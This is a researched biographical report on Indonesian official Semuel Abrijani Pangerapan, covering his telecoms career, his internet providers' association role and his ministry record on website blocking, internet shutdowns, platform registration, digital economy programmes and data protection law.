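# The career of Semuel Abrijani Pangerapan in Indonesia's internet industry and communications ministry

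## From telecoms business to the internet providers' association and the ministry

Semuel Abrijani Pangerapan (often spelled Samuel) is an Indonesian telecoms executive who became one of the country's most senior internet officials. He ran a telephone and internet company for about twenty years, chaired the association of Indonesian internet providers, and from 2016 to 2024 headed the part of the communications ministry that makes policy for websites, apps and other online services. He resigned in July 2024 after ransomware crippled a government data centre in Surabaya (Juwita, 2024, *Top communications ministry official resigns following ransomware attack*). In March 2026 the Jakarta Corruption Court, a court of first instance, sentenced him to six years in prison over the procurement of that data centre project.

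The ministry was then called the Ministry of Communication and Informatics (Kominfo), and the government has since renamed it the Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs (Komdigi). Under the regulation in force when Semuel joined, Kominfo's *Organisasi dan Tata Kerja Kementerian Komunikasi dan Informatika* (2016), a minister led the ministry, which was responsible to the President. Directorates general under the minister divided the work. Semuel headed the Directorate General of Informatics Applications, or Aptika, from *aplikasi informatika*. Aptika dealt with what people and offices did over networks, including online government services, electronic commerce and system security. Other directorates general handled frequencies and equipment, or public information.

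According to Kominfo's *Laporan Tahunan Direktorat Jenderal Aplikasi Informatika 2017* (2018), Aptika's annual report, the director-general formulates and carries out policy and technical standards for informatics applications and answers to the minister. Day to day, this means drafting norms, standards and procedures, giving technical guidance to those who have to follow them, evaluating the results, and managing a staff and a budget.

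The Indonesian Internet Service Providers Association (APJII) represents companies that sell internet access under government licences. Semuel moved from a licensed company to chairing the association, and from there into the ministry.

### Twenty years in telecoms

Semuel trained in management rather than engineering. Kominfo's official profile lists a Bachelor of Science in business administration from Fresno State in California, with a minor in information management. It also lists later conferences and short courses. He attended APRICOT, the main Asia-Pacific gathering of network operators, in 2004 and 2006, and the mobile industry's 3GSM congress in Cannes in 2005. Later entries include a meeting of South-East Asian telecoms ministers and officials in Bali in 2008 and a regional forum of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency, in Bangkok in 2014.

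His career began in 1994 at PT Reyka Wahana Perkasa, part of the Indonesian conglomerate Rajawali Group, according to Kominfo's *Laporan Tahunan Direktorat Jenderal Aplikasi Informatika 2019* (2020). In 1996 he became president director, roughly chief executive, of PT Jasnita Telekomindo. The company's founding deed was dated 25 January that year, according to *PT. Jasnita Telekomindo Tbk* (2024), a data page from the stockbroker KB Valbury.

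The two jobs may be more closely linked than their dates suggest. According to *Jasnita Telekomindo JAST* (2020), a blog post that appears to reproduce the company's promotional text, Jasnita was spun off from Rajawali's telecommunications division and bought soon afterwards by the Transpacific Group. If so, Semuel moved within one business group and then stayed on under a new owner. The blog post is weak evidence, but Kominfo's 2019 report also calls Jasnita a Transpacific company, which fits the reported purchase.

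Jasnita began with calling cards and internet telephony, which carries phone calls as data and costs less than ordinary calling. In 2000 it launched the Dolphin card for foreign workers and families who needed to call abroad, according to Jasnita Telekomindo's *History*. In 2009 it obtained an internet service provider licence and, later that year, a licence to build a nationwide fibre and 4G network. By 2014 it was handling communications for three large Jakarta properties, including the Grand Indonesia shopping centre. The company says it had the potential at that time to become one of the country's ten largest operators, and it names Telkom, the large state-owned operator, as a competitor.

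Jasnita's accounts suggest that Semuel was running a small firm in a market of very large ones. KB Valbury reports sales of about Rp 44 billion and a net loss of about Rp 6.5 billion for 2015, when Jasnita went through what it calls a major restructuring. The firm legally became an internet provider with its 2009 licence, three years before Semuel became chairman of the internet providers' association.

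Kominfo's documents conflict on when Semuel left Jasnita. The 2019 annual report, which he signed in June 2020, lists him as Jasnita's president director from 1996 "to the present", alongside his post as director-general. The ministry's profile of him gives 2016 as the end of the Jasnita job. Company records clarify only the later years. Jasnita listed on the Indonesian stock exchange on 16 May 2019, selling a quarter of its shares at Rp 246 each, or about Rp 50 billion in total, according to IDNFinancials' *Jasnita Telekomindo launches initial public offering of 203.406.700 shares* (2019). Yentoro was president director by September 2021, according to the minutes of a shareholders' meeting, Jasnita Telekomindo's *Ringkasan Risalah Rapat Umum Pemegang Saham Luar Biasa Kedua* (2021). Yentoro still held the post in June 2024, when Semuel was not on the board. Semuel is also not among the shareholders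 KB Valbury names for July 2024.

The filings contain nothing on 2016 to 2020, so they cannot settle the point alone, but the 2016 date is better supported. It coincides with his entry into government, and the International Institute of Communications' conference biography, *Semuel Abrijani Pangerapan*, also places his twenty-odd years running a telecoms business before his time at the ministry. The phrase in the 2019 report could easily come from an outdated curriculum vitae.

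### Chairing the internet providers

APJII elected Semuel chairman at its national congress in Bali, held from 4 to 6 July 2012, according to a short account by Moratelindo (2012), a network operator that took part. More than 140 companies with voting rights attended. They included internet service providers, which sell access to homes and offices, and network access providers, which sell those service providers connections to the wider internet. The companies voted by closed ballot for a management to serve from 2012 to 2015, and Sapto Anggoro became secretary general. Moratelindo did not report the vote count or name any rival candidates.

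The congress also discussed a proposal for a strategic business unit, or commercial arm, under the association. Moratelindo said it hoped the new management would unify the providers even though they compete. This is a constant difficulty for the chair of such an association, because the members share an interest in how the state treats them but are otherwise competitors.

The best-documented product of his term is a survey of internet users in 42 cities, which APJII commissioned from the research firm MarkPlus Insight in 2012. Based on the survey, Semuel told The Jakarta Post in 2013 that Indonesia had 63 million internet users, about a quarter of the population. About 65.7 per cent of users went online by smartphone, and 58.4 per cent were between 12 and 34 years old. The newspaper compared the total with 1.8 million users "in the first decade of the century", a date too vague to calculate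 a growth rate from.

Semuel compared the method to the quick count in a presidential election, in which Indonesian pollsters project the national result from the votes at a sample of polling stations. He also explained why APJII had not simply monitored internet addresses. Providers commonly assign addresses automatically as devices connect, and several people may use one address, as on a WiFi network, so the number of addresses would not match the number of users.

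The reasoning is partly sound, but the comparison with a quick count makes the survey look more reliable than it was. A quick count uses real ballots from places chosen to represent the whole electorate. The APJII survey covered cities and, according to the newspaper, included only respondents who used the internet for an average of three hours a day. Leaving out lighter users would lower an estimate, while projecting city habits onto the countryside would raise it. The Jakarta Post did not explain how MarkPlus calculated a national total from its respondents, so it seems safest to treat 63 million as an indication of scale.

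Semuel used the numbers to make an argument about demand. He said Indonesians went online mainly for social media, shopping and news, and that more of them were using the internet for work. He blamed the slow growth of earlier years partly on the lack of material in Indonesian, and cited the news site detik.com as a pioneer of the kind of content that would bring more people online. A new association, Klik Indonesia, had launched in December 2012 to promote local websites and apps, list them in one place and connect their makers with investors. Sapto Anggoro, APJII's secretary general, was one of its executives. In this interview Semuel spoke for an industry seeking customers and made no demands of the government on licences, tariffs or content rules. His stance towards the regulator during these years is much less clear than his view of the market.

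His other prominent task was the Internet Governance Forum of 2013. The forum is an annual meeting, convened by the United Nations, where governments, companies, engineers and civil-society groups discuss internet policy without taking binding decisions. The eighth session took place in Bali, three years before his appointment to the ministry. Kominfo, which employed Semuel when it published the entry, lists him as chair of the organising committee but does not describe what he did in the role.

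Accounts differ on the length of his term at APJII. Kominfo gives 2012 to 2015, while Juwita (2024), in *Pejabat tinggi Kemenkominfo mundur pascaserangan ransomware*, the Indonesian version of the newspaper's resignation story, gives four years ending in May 2015. If he first took the chair at the Bali congress in July 2012, a term ending in May 2015 would have lasted a little under three years, not four. Moratelindo, writing at the time of the vote, described a mandate for 2012 to 2015, which supports the shorter term. Both accounts end in 2015, and APNIC's *Henri Kasyfi Soemartono*, a candidate biography from the body that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, shows a new APJII secretary general from that year, which would fit a change of the whole management.

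### The appointment of 2016

Mariam Barata, secretary of the Aptika directorate general, served as its acting director-general from April to October 2016, according to Kominfo's 2019 report. Semuel's entry in the report gives only the year 2016, but the end of Barata's acting period suggests that he took over in October. Juwita's figure of eight years in the post would then be rounded up from seven years and nine months.

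He appears to have come from outside the civil service, since every post listed for him before 2016 is in a private company. This was unusual among senior Aptika officials. The 2019 report profiles six others, and all the earlier posts it lists for them are in the ministry.

Neither of the ministry's profiles of him describes how it selected him. The 2014 civil service law, already in force in 2016, did provide a route for outsiders. In Kominfo's *Pengisian Jabatan Pimpinan Tinggi Madya* (2021), a recruitment notice for a different director-general, the ministry invited civil servants and others to apply through open selection under that law. But a notice for another post five years later is not evidence of how he was chosen. It remains unclear whether he competed against other candidates and who sat on any selection panel.

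The appointment also has a political background. Juwita reported that during the 2014 election Semuel sat on the permanent executive committee of Seknas Jokowi, a group of Joko Widodo's supporters. Seknas is short for Sekretariat Nasional (national secretariat). Widodo won that election and was president for the whole of Semuel's time at the ministry. Semuel's membership does not show that the group, or anyone close to the president, secured him a post two years later. His record in the industry would also have made him a plausible candidate. Without an account of the selection, it is impossible to say how much either factor mattered.

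### The office he took over

In 2017, Semuel's first full year, Aptika consisted of a secretariat and five directorates. At the end of the year it had 215 civil servants, 173 of them with at least a bachelor's degree, and another 96 headquarters staff who were not civil servants. The table shows each unit's staff and the budget line for its field, both from Kominfo's annual report.

| Unit | Civil servants, end of 2017 | Budget, Rp billion | Spent, Rp billion |
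|---|---|---|---|
| Secretariat | 47 | 47.8 | 46.0 |
| e-Government | 37 | 10.8 | 10.4 |
| e-Business | 23 | 17.5 | 13.0 |
| Informatics Empowerment (public skills and access) | 30 | 22.9 | 22.6 |
| Informatics Industry Empowerment | 36 | 15.7 | 14.9 |
| Information Security | 42 | 249.9 | 218.1 |
| Total | 215 | 364.6 | 325.0 |

Aptika spread its civil servants fairly evenly but concentrated its budget on information security, which had a fifth of the civil servants and 69 per cent of the money. E-government, one of the three fields in which Kominfo wanted Aptika to lead, had 3 per cent of the budget. Information security also accounted for about four-fifths of the money that Aptika left unspent that year.

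The annual report's chapter on information security opens with the handling of websites that carry "negative content", the ministry's term for material such as pornography and gambling, and later describes a machine for finding such content automatically. It also covers conventional security work, including a framework for protecting strategic national sectors, monitoring networks for attacks and responding to incidents in government systems, as well as digital signatures and enforcement of the Electronic Information and Transactions Law (ITE Law), Indonesia's basic internet statute. The budget table has a single line for the whole field, so the Rp 249.9 billion cannot be read as spending on defence against hackers alone, and some of it probably paid for website blocking.

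The structure he inherited lasted less than two years. A ministerial regulation of 2 August 2018 reorganised Aptika, and the list of directorates that Kominfo published for 2019 no longer includes one for information security. It has directorates for government application services, governance, the digital economy and the "control" of informatics applications, while Informatics Empowerment kept its name. Aptika's 2019 budget was Rp 252.8 billion, and the control directorate received the largest share, Rp 97.9 billion.

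## Blocking websites and registering online platforms

Aptika's power to block parts of the internet came from the ITE Law, the internet statute that parliament passed in 2008 and amended in 2016, the year Semuel took office, and again in 2024. The 2016 amendment added paragraphs 2a and 2b to Article 40. According to the text in Sitabuana, Kurnia and colleagues' *Kebijakan Pemblokiran Internet di Indonesia* (2020), a legal study of internet blocking, paragraph 2a obliges the government to prevent the spread and use of electronic information whose content the law prohibits. Paragraph 2b allows the government to cut off access to unlawful material or to order an electronic system operator (PSE, from *penyelenggara sistem elektronik*) to do so. A PSE is anyone who runs a website, app or other online service.

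Neither paragraph lists the prohibited content, and the power extends to whatever other Indonesian statutes forbid. In practice, the ministry's categories have included pornography, gambling, fraud, drugs, copyright infringement and radicalism. The ministry also relied on two older rules, Government Regulation 82 of 2012 and Ministerial Regulation 19 of 2014, the second of which deals specifically with websites carrying "negative content".

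### How an order reached the providers

When Semuel arrived, the ministry's staff looked for such content by hand, or waited for a request from another ministry or a complaint from the public. They kept the addresses they wanted blocked in a database called Trust+. Journalists later challenged the blocking power in the Constitutional Court. According to their petition, as set out in Mahkamah Konstitusi's *Putusan Nomor 81/PUU-XVIII/2020*, the ministry instructed every internet provider to block the sites on the Trust+ blacklist. Semuel had represented these companies as chairman of APJII until 2015.

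Trust+ worked through the domain name system (DNS), which translates a website's name into the numerical address that computers use. When a customer requests a listed name, the internet provider withholds the correct address, so the site does not open. Kominfo acknowledged in its 2017 annual report that the system could block only by domain or server name. This meant it could block a whole site, but not a single article or social network account. The ministry needed the platform's cooperation to block those.

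Because manual searching was slow, the ministry introduced a machine called AIS, short for *mesin pengais konten negatif* (roughly "negative-content scavenger"), which officially went into service on 3 January 2018. An operator enters keywords, and within five to ten minutes AIS returns matching websites and social media accounts, with an indication of how far the material might spread. Staff check each result and save a screenshot as evidence, and a separate team then arranges the block with internet providers or the platform. The Trust+ staff joined this operation, which the ministry named Cyber Drone 9 after the room that housed the machines. The ministry's public relations office promised that the team would not monitor all internet users.

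The human check mattered because AIS made many mistakes. Kominfo said the system was 62.71 per cent accurate up to November 2019 but did not define accuracy. If the figure was the share of results that staff confirmed as unlawful, more than a third were not confirmed.

Aptika's reports do not give a price for AIS, which probably came out of the broad information security budget.

### What the blocking figures measure

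Aptika's most detailed breakdown is for 2017, the year before AIS began operating. The table gives Kominfo's cumulative totals and the number of new blocks, found by subtracting the previous year's totals from them.

| Category | New blocks in 2017 | Cumulative total, end of 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 8,647 | 776,882 |
| Gambling | 3,647 | 7,443 |
| Fraud and illegal trade | 1,922 | 2,868 |
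| Intellectual property | 186 | 361 |
| Radicalism | 114 | 202 |
| Ethnic, religious and racial hostility | 96 | 183 |
| Drugs | 84 | 89 |
| Internet security | 11 | 15 |
| Violence | 3 | 3 |
| Children | 0 | 3 |
| Total before unblocking | 14,710 | 788,049 |

The ministry's headline figure for the year was 14,795. It added the 85 sites it unblocked to the 14,710 new blocks, when it should have subtracted them. The error is small, but it means the figure counts administrative actions rather than newly inaccessible sites.

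Kominfo received 60,135 complaints from the public in 2017, up from 6,357 in 2016. Of the 2017 complaints, 16,742 concerned ethnic, religious or racial hostility, but only 96 new sites were blocked in that category. One likely reason is that people were complaining about social media posts, which a DNS block cannot single out.

Kominfo reported blocking 201,315 websites and 93,856 items on social media in 2019. The website figure is almost fourteen times the number of new blocks in 2017. The arrival of AIS may explain the rise, but the two years may not be comparable. Another page of the same report describes the 201,315 as "reports" that Aptika had handled, and several reports can concern one site.

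Even an accurate count of blocks would measure only the amount of blocking. It would count a gambling page and a news site with thousands of articles equally. If the owner of a blocked site moves it to a new domain name and that is blocked too, the total rises by one although nothing has changed for users. The count also doesn't show how many blocking decisions were wrong.

### Telegram, July 2017

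The partial block of Telegram, a messaging service with encrypted chats and large public channels, was the first big dispute of Semuel's time in office. On 14 July 2017, the ministry told all internet providers to block 11 Telegram domain names, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's *Communication and Informatics Ministry Explains The Blocking of Telegram* (2017). Telegram's web version stopped working, but the phone app still worked, and Semuel said the ministry was looking into blocking that too, according to The Jakarta Post's *Govt blocks web-based Telegram app* (2017).

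Semuel said in a statement that the ministry's block was meant to preserve the unity of the state, and that terrorist groups were using Telegram to teach bomb-making, organise attacks and spread ideas that conflicted with Indonesian law (BenarNews, *Indonesia Blocks Telegram Channels to Curb Radical Propaganda*, 2017). Sitabuana and colleagues list this block among those the government based on Article 40.

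Critics mostly objected that the measure was too blunt. Enda Nasution, a social media activist, told BenarNews that the government should have warned users and the company first and used blocking only as a last resort. Iman Nugroho of the Alliance of Independent Journalists compared it to burning down a barn to kill a rat. Ridlwan Habib, a terrorism researcher, expected Islamic State supporters to move to another app, where intelligence officers would find them harder to follow.

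The ministry answered the first objection by saying that it had sent Telegram six emails since March 2016 asking it to remove radical content, and had received no reply. Pavel Durov, Telegram's chief executive, at first denied that the company had received the emails, but on 16 July he admitted that it had and apologised.

Habib's objection had better support. Indonesia at Melbourne, a University of Melbourne site, published an analysis by a researcher who had followed several dozen pro-Islamic State groups on Telegram since 2015. Most of their chat was social, and members preferred to plan attacks in person. After the block, some began trying Threema, another encrypted app, or browsers that hide a user's location. The researcher concluded that the block was useful for making a technology company obey the government but would do little against extremism.

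This fits the way the dispute ended. Rudiantara, the communications minister, had demanded from the start that Telegram write a procedure for filtering radical content itself, according to Tempo's *Minister Demands Counter-Radicalism SOP from Telegram*. He also wanted a direct channel to the company and a Telegram office in Indonesia. Durov flew to Jakarta, and on 1 August the minister lifted the threat of a full ban, as Karmini (2017) reported in *Indonesia lifts threat to ban encrypted app Telegram*. Semuel said the 11 domain names would be working again that week, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's *Minister Rudiantara Meets with Telegram CEO Pavel Durov* (2017).

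Official accounts attribute the decision to "the ministry". Semuel announced and explained the block, while Rudiantara set the conditions and made the agreement. It is unclear which of them first proposed the block.

### Jakarta and Papua, 2019

In 2019 the government went beyond closing particular sites and restricted whole services, and then the internet itself, in places where there was unrest.

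The ministry restricted social media in Jakarta during the protests of 22 May 2019 against the official result of the presidential election. Global Voices' *Indonesian court allows internet blocking amid social unrest* (2021) describes the internet as "cut" in the capital, but Sitabuana and colleagues describe a narrower limit on social media, which is probably more accurate. They cite the same two paragraphs of Article 40 as the legal ground.

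The restrictions in Papua, which has a long-standing independence movement, went much further. Protests spread there in August after the arrest and discriminatory treatment of Papuan students in East Java. The plaintiffs who later sued over the restrictions said the first slowdown lasted from 1 p.m. to 8:30 p.m. on 19 August, according to the Jakarta State Administrative Court's *Decision No.230/G/TF/2019/PTUN-JKT*. On 21 August the ministry cut off mobile data entirely. Its acting head of public relations, Ferdinandus Setu, said the cutoff would last until the authorities had restored security, as the Cabinet Secretariat (2019) reported.

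On 3 September Rudiantara said that switching the internet back on would technically take only hours. The ministry was restoring access gradually to stop hoaxes and provocation from spreading, according to the Cabinet Secretariat (2019). On 23 September the ministry restricted data services again, this time in the Papuan town of Wamena.

Sitabuana and colleagues collected the objections:

- The Southeast Asia Freedom of Expression Network (SAFEnet), a digital rights group, called internet shutdowns a tool of repression.
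- A member of Indonesia's human rights commission said the Papua shutdown violated human rights.
- Michelle Bachelet, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said it probably conflicted with freedom of expression and could make tensions worse.
- The national ombudsman asked the ministry to review the policy after complaints about damage to business, social life and public services.

The ministry generally replied that it did not block in order to oppress anyone, and that it was restricting people who used technology to disrupt the country, not free expression as such. This is a reasonable defence of blocking a particular channel, but a much weaker defence of a shutdown, which cuts off local clinics as well as people spreading hoaxes.

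Seven organisations, including SAFEnet and the Alliance of Independent Journalists (AJI), sued in November 2019, and the Jakarta State Administrative Court ruled for them on 3 June 2020. The court found that the slowdowns and cut-offs of August and September 2019 were unlawful acts by government bodies or officials, according to SAFEnet's *Jakarta PTUN Declares Termination of Internet Access in Papua and West Papua* (2020). AJI reported that the judges held that the government had not followed the procedures for restricting human rights in the constitution and human rights conventions. They ordered the defendants to pay the court costs but did not require them to apologise.

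The defendants were the communications minister and the president. This was an administrative case about whether the government had acted lawfully, and nobody faced a criminal charge, although some English-language reports called the defendants "guilty". Semuel was not a defendant, and the announcements on Papua described above came from Rudiantara and the ministry's spokesman. Semuel's directorate was responsible for controlling online content, but that alone does not show what part he played in the decision.

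By the time of the ruling, Johnny G. Plate had replaced Rudiantara as minister. Plate appealed on 12 June 2020, according to *Government files appeal against court's rule on Papua internet block* (Nurita, 2020), so the June ruling was not yet final. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Muhammad Isnur, had said that people harmed by the shutdown could sue for compensation once the ruling became binding.

### Semuel defends the power in court

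Later that year Semuel defended the blocking power in person before the Constitutional Court, in a case brought by the journalists' alliance and Arnoldus Belau, a reporter for the Papuan news site suarapapua.com, which the ministry had blocked. According to their petition, the ministry had explained the block in a letter of 21 November 2016, shortly after Semuel took office. The letter cited "negative" content without specifying it. Its reference number contains the initials of Semuel's directorate general, but this does not establish that he made the decision.

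The petitioners in the Mahkamah Konstitusi case objected to the procedure in paragraph 2b, which did not require the government to issue a written decision before blocking a site. Without one, the owner might not know what the offence was and would have no clear document to challenge in an administrative court. No judge reviewed the order in advance either. The petitioners asked the court to require a written decision for every block. They argued that the existing method often blocked the wrong sites.

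Responding for the government on 17 November 2020, Semuel said that anyone who felt wronged by a block could file an administrative complaint and then an appeal under the Government Administration Law, according to the Constitutional Court's *Govt: Citizens Can File Administrative Complaint against Content Restriction* (2020). This answers the charge that there was no remedy, but it does not fully meet the petitioners' point, because a complaint comes after the site has been blocked and it is hard to argue against a decision that gives no reasons. The court nevertheless left the blocking power in place in 2021, as Global Voices reported.

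### Registration and the blocks of July 2022

The ministry was meanwhile developing registration as a second way to control online services. In 2017, Kominfo already had a registration service for private electronic system operators, and Aptika was revising the ministerial regulation behind it.

Plate issued Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020 a week after Semuel's court appearance. It made the duty to register much harder for foreign companies to ignore. The regulation requires private operators, Indonesian or foreign, to register with the ministry if they serve users in Indonesia, and allows the ministry to block those that do not. Registered operators must also take down prohibited content within 24 hours of an order, or within four hours in urgent cases, and give the authorities access to data for supervision and law enforcement. The regulation belongs to the same body of rules as Government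 Regulation 71 of 2019 on electronic systems.

The ministry presented registration as an administrative step that would put foreign and domestic companies under the same rules. Digital rights groups, including SAFEnet, were more worried about the requirements that came with it. They argued that terms such as "disturbs the public" were too vague, that the deadlines would push companies to delete content before assessing it, and that the rules on data access threatened users' privacy.

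On 30 July 2022 the ministry blocked several services that had missed the deadline, including PayPal, Yahoo and the games platform Steam. The PayPal block caused particular anger because customers could not access their money. Semuel announced the next day that PayPal would reopen for five days so that they could move it, but this did not address the objections to the regulation. Services that registered came back within days.

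Blocking put pressure on companies in 2022, as it had on Telegram in 2017. The ministry had pointed to unlawful material and months of unanswered requests in Telegram's case, but it could block PayPal and Steam just for failing to register. The minister had made the registration rule, while Semuel ran the directorate general that applied it, and he explained the results in public.

The second amendment of the ITE Law extended this use of blocking as a penalty. The December 2023 text of the bill, published by the criminal justice research group ICJR (2023), required operators to state a minimum age for their services, verify child users and provide a way to report abuses of children's rights. Penalties for failing to do so ranged from a written warning and a fine to suspension and loss of access.

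## Digital economy programmes and rules on personal data and AI

Besides blocking websites, the directorate general, Aptika, was responsible for getting more Indonesians to do business online. Kominfo's official profile of Semuel lists this work first among his duties, ahead of blocking. Most of the programmes had numerical targets, and Aptika usually reported meeting them. The table gives the main figures from its annual report for 2019.

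| Programme | Target | Reported result | What Aptika counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small firms online, 2017–2019 | 8 million | 17,113,220 | Firms selling on online marketplaces |
| Visits to traditional markets, 2019 | 20 cities and districts | 39,233 | Small firms that Aptika says it put online |
| Farmers and fishers online, 2019 | 300,000 | 302,342 | People and groups joining an app |
| Startups, 2019 | 430 | 456 | Teams taking part |
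| Digital literacy, 2019 | Not stated | 36,235 | Participants |

### Small firms, farmers and fishers

In mid-2017 Aptika began a programme to bring eight million small firms onto online marketplaces such as Tokopedia, Bukalapak and Shopee by 2019. Aptika eventually reported 17.1 million firms, more than double the target, but very few of them came from its own fieldwork.

The 2019 fieldwork was a campaign called Grebeg Pasar, aimed at traders in traditional markets who had never sold online. According to Kominfo, 24 volunteers spent two weeks visiting six markets in each city or district, after a day's training from marketplaces and payment companies. They helped traders open a marketplace account and upload their goods. They reached 39,233 firms, or about 330 per market, which is plausible for a campaign of that size.

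The 39,233 firms cover one year and the 17.1 million cover three, so a fairer comparison is with the 5,919,333 firms that Aptika counted on marketplaces in 2019 alone. The campaign's share is still only 0.7 per cent. There was also a wide gap in 2017, the programme's first year. According to Kominfo, 12,507 people attended its training sessions that year and a partner organisation, Nurbaya Initiatives, brought 81,686 firms online, while seven marketplaces accounted for 4.6 million.

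Marketplaces recruit sellers because they earn money from them, so many of these firms would probably have joined without a government programme. Aptika also added up the totals from several marketplaces, so a shop selling on both Tokopedia and Shopee would count twice unless someone removed the duplicates.

The targets are also hard to interpret. Aptika compared the 5.9 million firms of 2019 with two targets. The total was almost 24 times the annual target of 250,000, but only 14 per cent above the target of 5.2 million in the ministry's strategic plan. The market campaign alone would have reached 16 per cent of the 250,000 target.

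Aptika ran a similar programme for farmers with no more than two hectares and fishers with boats of up to ten gross tonnes. It worked with app developers whose products offered farming advice, information on stocks, loans or a place to sell the catch or harvest. In 2017 it reported 333,515 registered users, although it had trained only 4,760 people. The total included 101,544 fishers, exactly the sum of the report's user counts for the online fish market Aruna (48,128) and what appears to be the information app Nelpin (53,416), so a person who used both could again have been counted twice. By 2019 the cumulative total for farmers and fishers was 1,042,177.

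Aptika wanted these programmes to raise incomes and welfare, but its headline results do not measure either. A registration does not show that a farmer sold anything through the app or got a better price. A consultants' roadmap from 2017 only estimated what digitalisation could add, including $1.4 billion in GDP from precision farming. To measure the effect, Aptika would have needed to track traders' and farmers' earnings after they signed up and compare them with those of similar people who had not.

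A smaller scheme, with "one million domains" in its name, offered small firms, schools, villages and community groups free Indonesian web addresses for a year. Aptika gave out 13,294 domains in 2017.

### Startups and digital literacy

Semuel expanded the 1000 Startups movement, which started before he took office. Kominfo's 2019 report dates it to October 2016, but the 2017 report lists an opening seminar in Jakarta on 30 July 2016, when Mariam Barata was acting director-general.

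The programme planned to select participants in stages. Each year, 8,000 people would attend a motivational seminar, 4,000 would go on to workshops, 2,000 would build a prototype at a hackathon and 1,000 would enter a "bootcamp" with mentors. Of these, 200 would get about three months of incubation, or close support while they launched a business. This was supposed to produce 1,000 startups over five years. The target seems to be based on counting each participant as a startup, although teams usually had three to five members.

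By the end of 2017 the programme had 121 teams, of which 36 had completed every stage and 85 were in incubation. In 2019 Aptika reported 456 startups against a target of 430. Of these, 177 came from the main programme, 171 from Startup Weekend Indonesia events and 108 from work with partners. Aptika had moved the main programme's 2019 incubation stage to early 2020, so the 456 are better understood as early-stage teams than as working companies.

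Aptika acknowledged this weakness in its 2019 report, which cited an estimate by the news site Tech in Asia that about 90 per cent of startups fail, and said the country now needed to help existing startups grow as well as create more. For 2020 it set a much smaller goal of 100 good startups, 25 of them ready for a first round of investment. Aptika also ran Nexticorn, which introduced more established companies to investors. At Nexticorn's November 2019 meeting in Bali, 97 startups met 134 venture capital firms.

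Semuel's profile names him as founder and steering member of Siberkreasi, the national digital literacy movement, from 2017. The movement brought together government, companies, universities and community groups. In 2019, an election year, Aptika's literacy work focused on recognising hoaxes. It used mobile phone quizzes and trained teachers to pass the material on to new pupils. The report lists 36,235 participants, ten books, three videos and 2,833 volunteer "digital guides" who were to help people in their own communities.

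At a webinar in April 2022, Semuel said Indonesia's digital literacy index stood at 3.49 out of 5, a middling score that needed to improve, according to VOI's *Internet Users In Indonesia Increase* (2022). He called raising it a shared responsibility. The index does not measure what Siberkreasi achieved, because it does not separate Siberkreasi participants from everyone else.

### Government Regulation 71 and the location of data

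Government Regulation 71 of 2019 replaced the 2012 regulation on electronic systems. The most disputed change concerned where operators had to keep their data. The old regulation required operators of electronic systems for a "public service" to put their data centres and disaster recovery centres in Indonesia. "Public service" was broad enough to cover many private companies, for which a foreign cloud service might be cheaper or better.

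The new regulation requires public operators, meaning government agencies and the bodies they appoint, to manage, process and store their data in Indonesia unless the necessary storage technology is unavailable there. Private operators may keep data abroad, provided Indonesian authorities can still supervise them and obtain access for law enforcement. Financial companies must also follow their own regulators' rules.

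The change loosened the rules for businesses, which fits Aptika's aim of attracting digital companies. The state gave up control over where private data was stored in exchange for a right of access to it, and that right later became one of the main objections to the platform registration rules. The state's own data still had to be stored in Indonesia, so the quality of domestic data centres mattered a great deal.

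Kominfo acknowledged in its 2019 report that, as operator of SiMAYA, an office correspondence system for government agencies, it had to comply with the regulation's rules on the placement of data and disaster recovery centres, service continuity plans and security. Safeguards of this kind came into question when the government lost data in 2024.

The 2019 report says that Aptika "ratified" the regulation, which overstates its role, since the president signs government regulations. Aptika's staff did help write Articles 51 to 78, which deal with electronic signatures and the certificates that prove who made them, and drew on European Union rules and a United Nations model law. Aptika had also just finished revising a ministerial regulation on electronic certification, but dropped the draft because the 2012 regulation it was based on was about to be replaced.

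### The Personal Data Protection Law

Kominfo began drafting a personal data law in early 2014, more than two years before Semuel arrived. Rules on personal data were already scattered across at least 32 laws, in fields from banking to health, according to a count by the human rights group ELSAM. Enforcement was also slight. Kominfo's 2019 report lists only three cases that year in which its investigators dealt with people spreading personal data online, two of which had reached a verdict.

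The justice ministry finished checking the bill against other laws on 6 May 2019, but in November Aptika was still incorporating comments from other ministries and collecting their initials. President Widodo sent the bill to parliament in January 2020. Parliament passed it on 20 September 2022, and it came into force on 17 October as Law 27 of 2022, the PDP Law.

The law covers companies, individuals and public bodies. Those that decide how and why to use personal data have several main duties:

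- They need a legal ground for using the data, such as consent, a contract or a legal obligation.
- They must keep the data secure and assess the risks before any high-risk use.
- They must let people see and correct their data, and in certain cases have it deleted.
- If protection fails, they must notify the people affected and the supervisory agency in writing within 72 hours.

Administrative penalties include a written warning, a temporary halt to processing, and a fine of up to 2 per cent of annual revenue. Criminal penalties include up to five years in prison for unlawfully using someone's data, or for unlawfully collecting it for gain in a way that could harm them. Unlawful disclosure carries up to four years, and falsifying personal data for gain up to six. A fine based on revenue suits a company much better than a ministry, so supervision of public bodies is especially important.

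Supervision was also the issue that delayed the bill longest. The government wanted the supervisor to sit under Kominfo, while members of parliament's Commission I, which handles communications, wanted an independent body. A unit inside the ministry could probably have started work sooner, with existing staff. But Kominfo ran government email and office systems, so it would have been supervising its own handling of data. The final law requires the president to set up an agency that answers to the president, which places the supervisor outside the ministry but not outside the government's control.

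Semuel led the directorate general that prepared the bill, so he had a large part in the work. The government's position on the supervisor does not show which arrangement he personally preferred.

When Semuel resigned in July 2024, the president had not created the agency, and the government had not issued the main implementing regulation. Both were still missing when the law's two-year transition period ended that October, and the agency still did not exist in mid-2025. Police and prosecutors could use the criminal provisions without it, but there was no agency to impose the administrative fines.

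### The AI ethics circular

Aptika's first AI projects were small. Its 2019 report describes a chatbot that Kominfo launched with Prosa, an Indonesian language-technology startup, to tell users whether a phrase or an article was a known hoax. The chatbot ran on Telegram, which the ministry had partly blocked two years earlier, and could not check photos or videos.

On 19 December 2023, Budi Arie Setiadi, minister since July, issued the ministry's main statement on AI, Circular 9 of 2023 on the ethics of artificial intelligence. According to ANTARA (2023), it is addressed to businesses that do AI-based programming and to public and private electronic system operators. The minister listed its values as inclusivity, accessibility, security, humanity, credibility and accountability. Under the circular, companies should also protect privacy, plan for risks and crises, and keep AI from setting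 policy or making decisions on matters affecting humanity.

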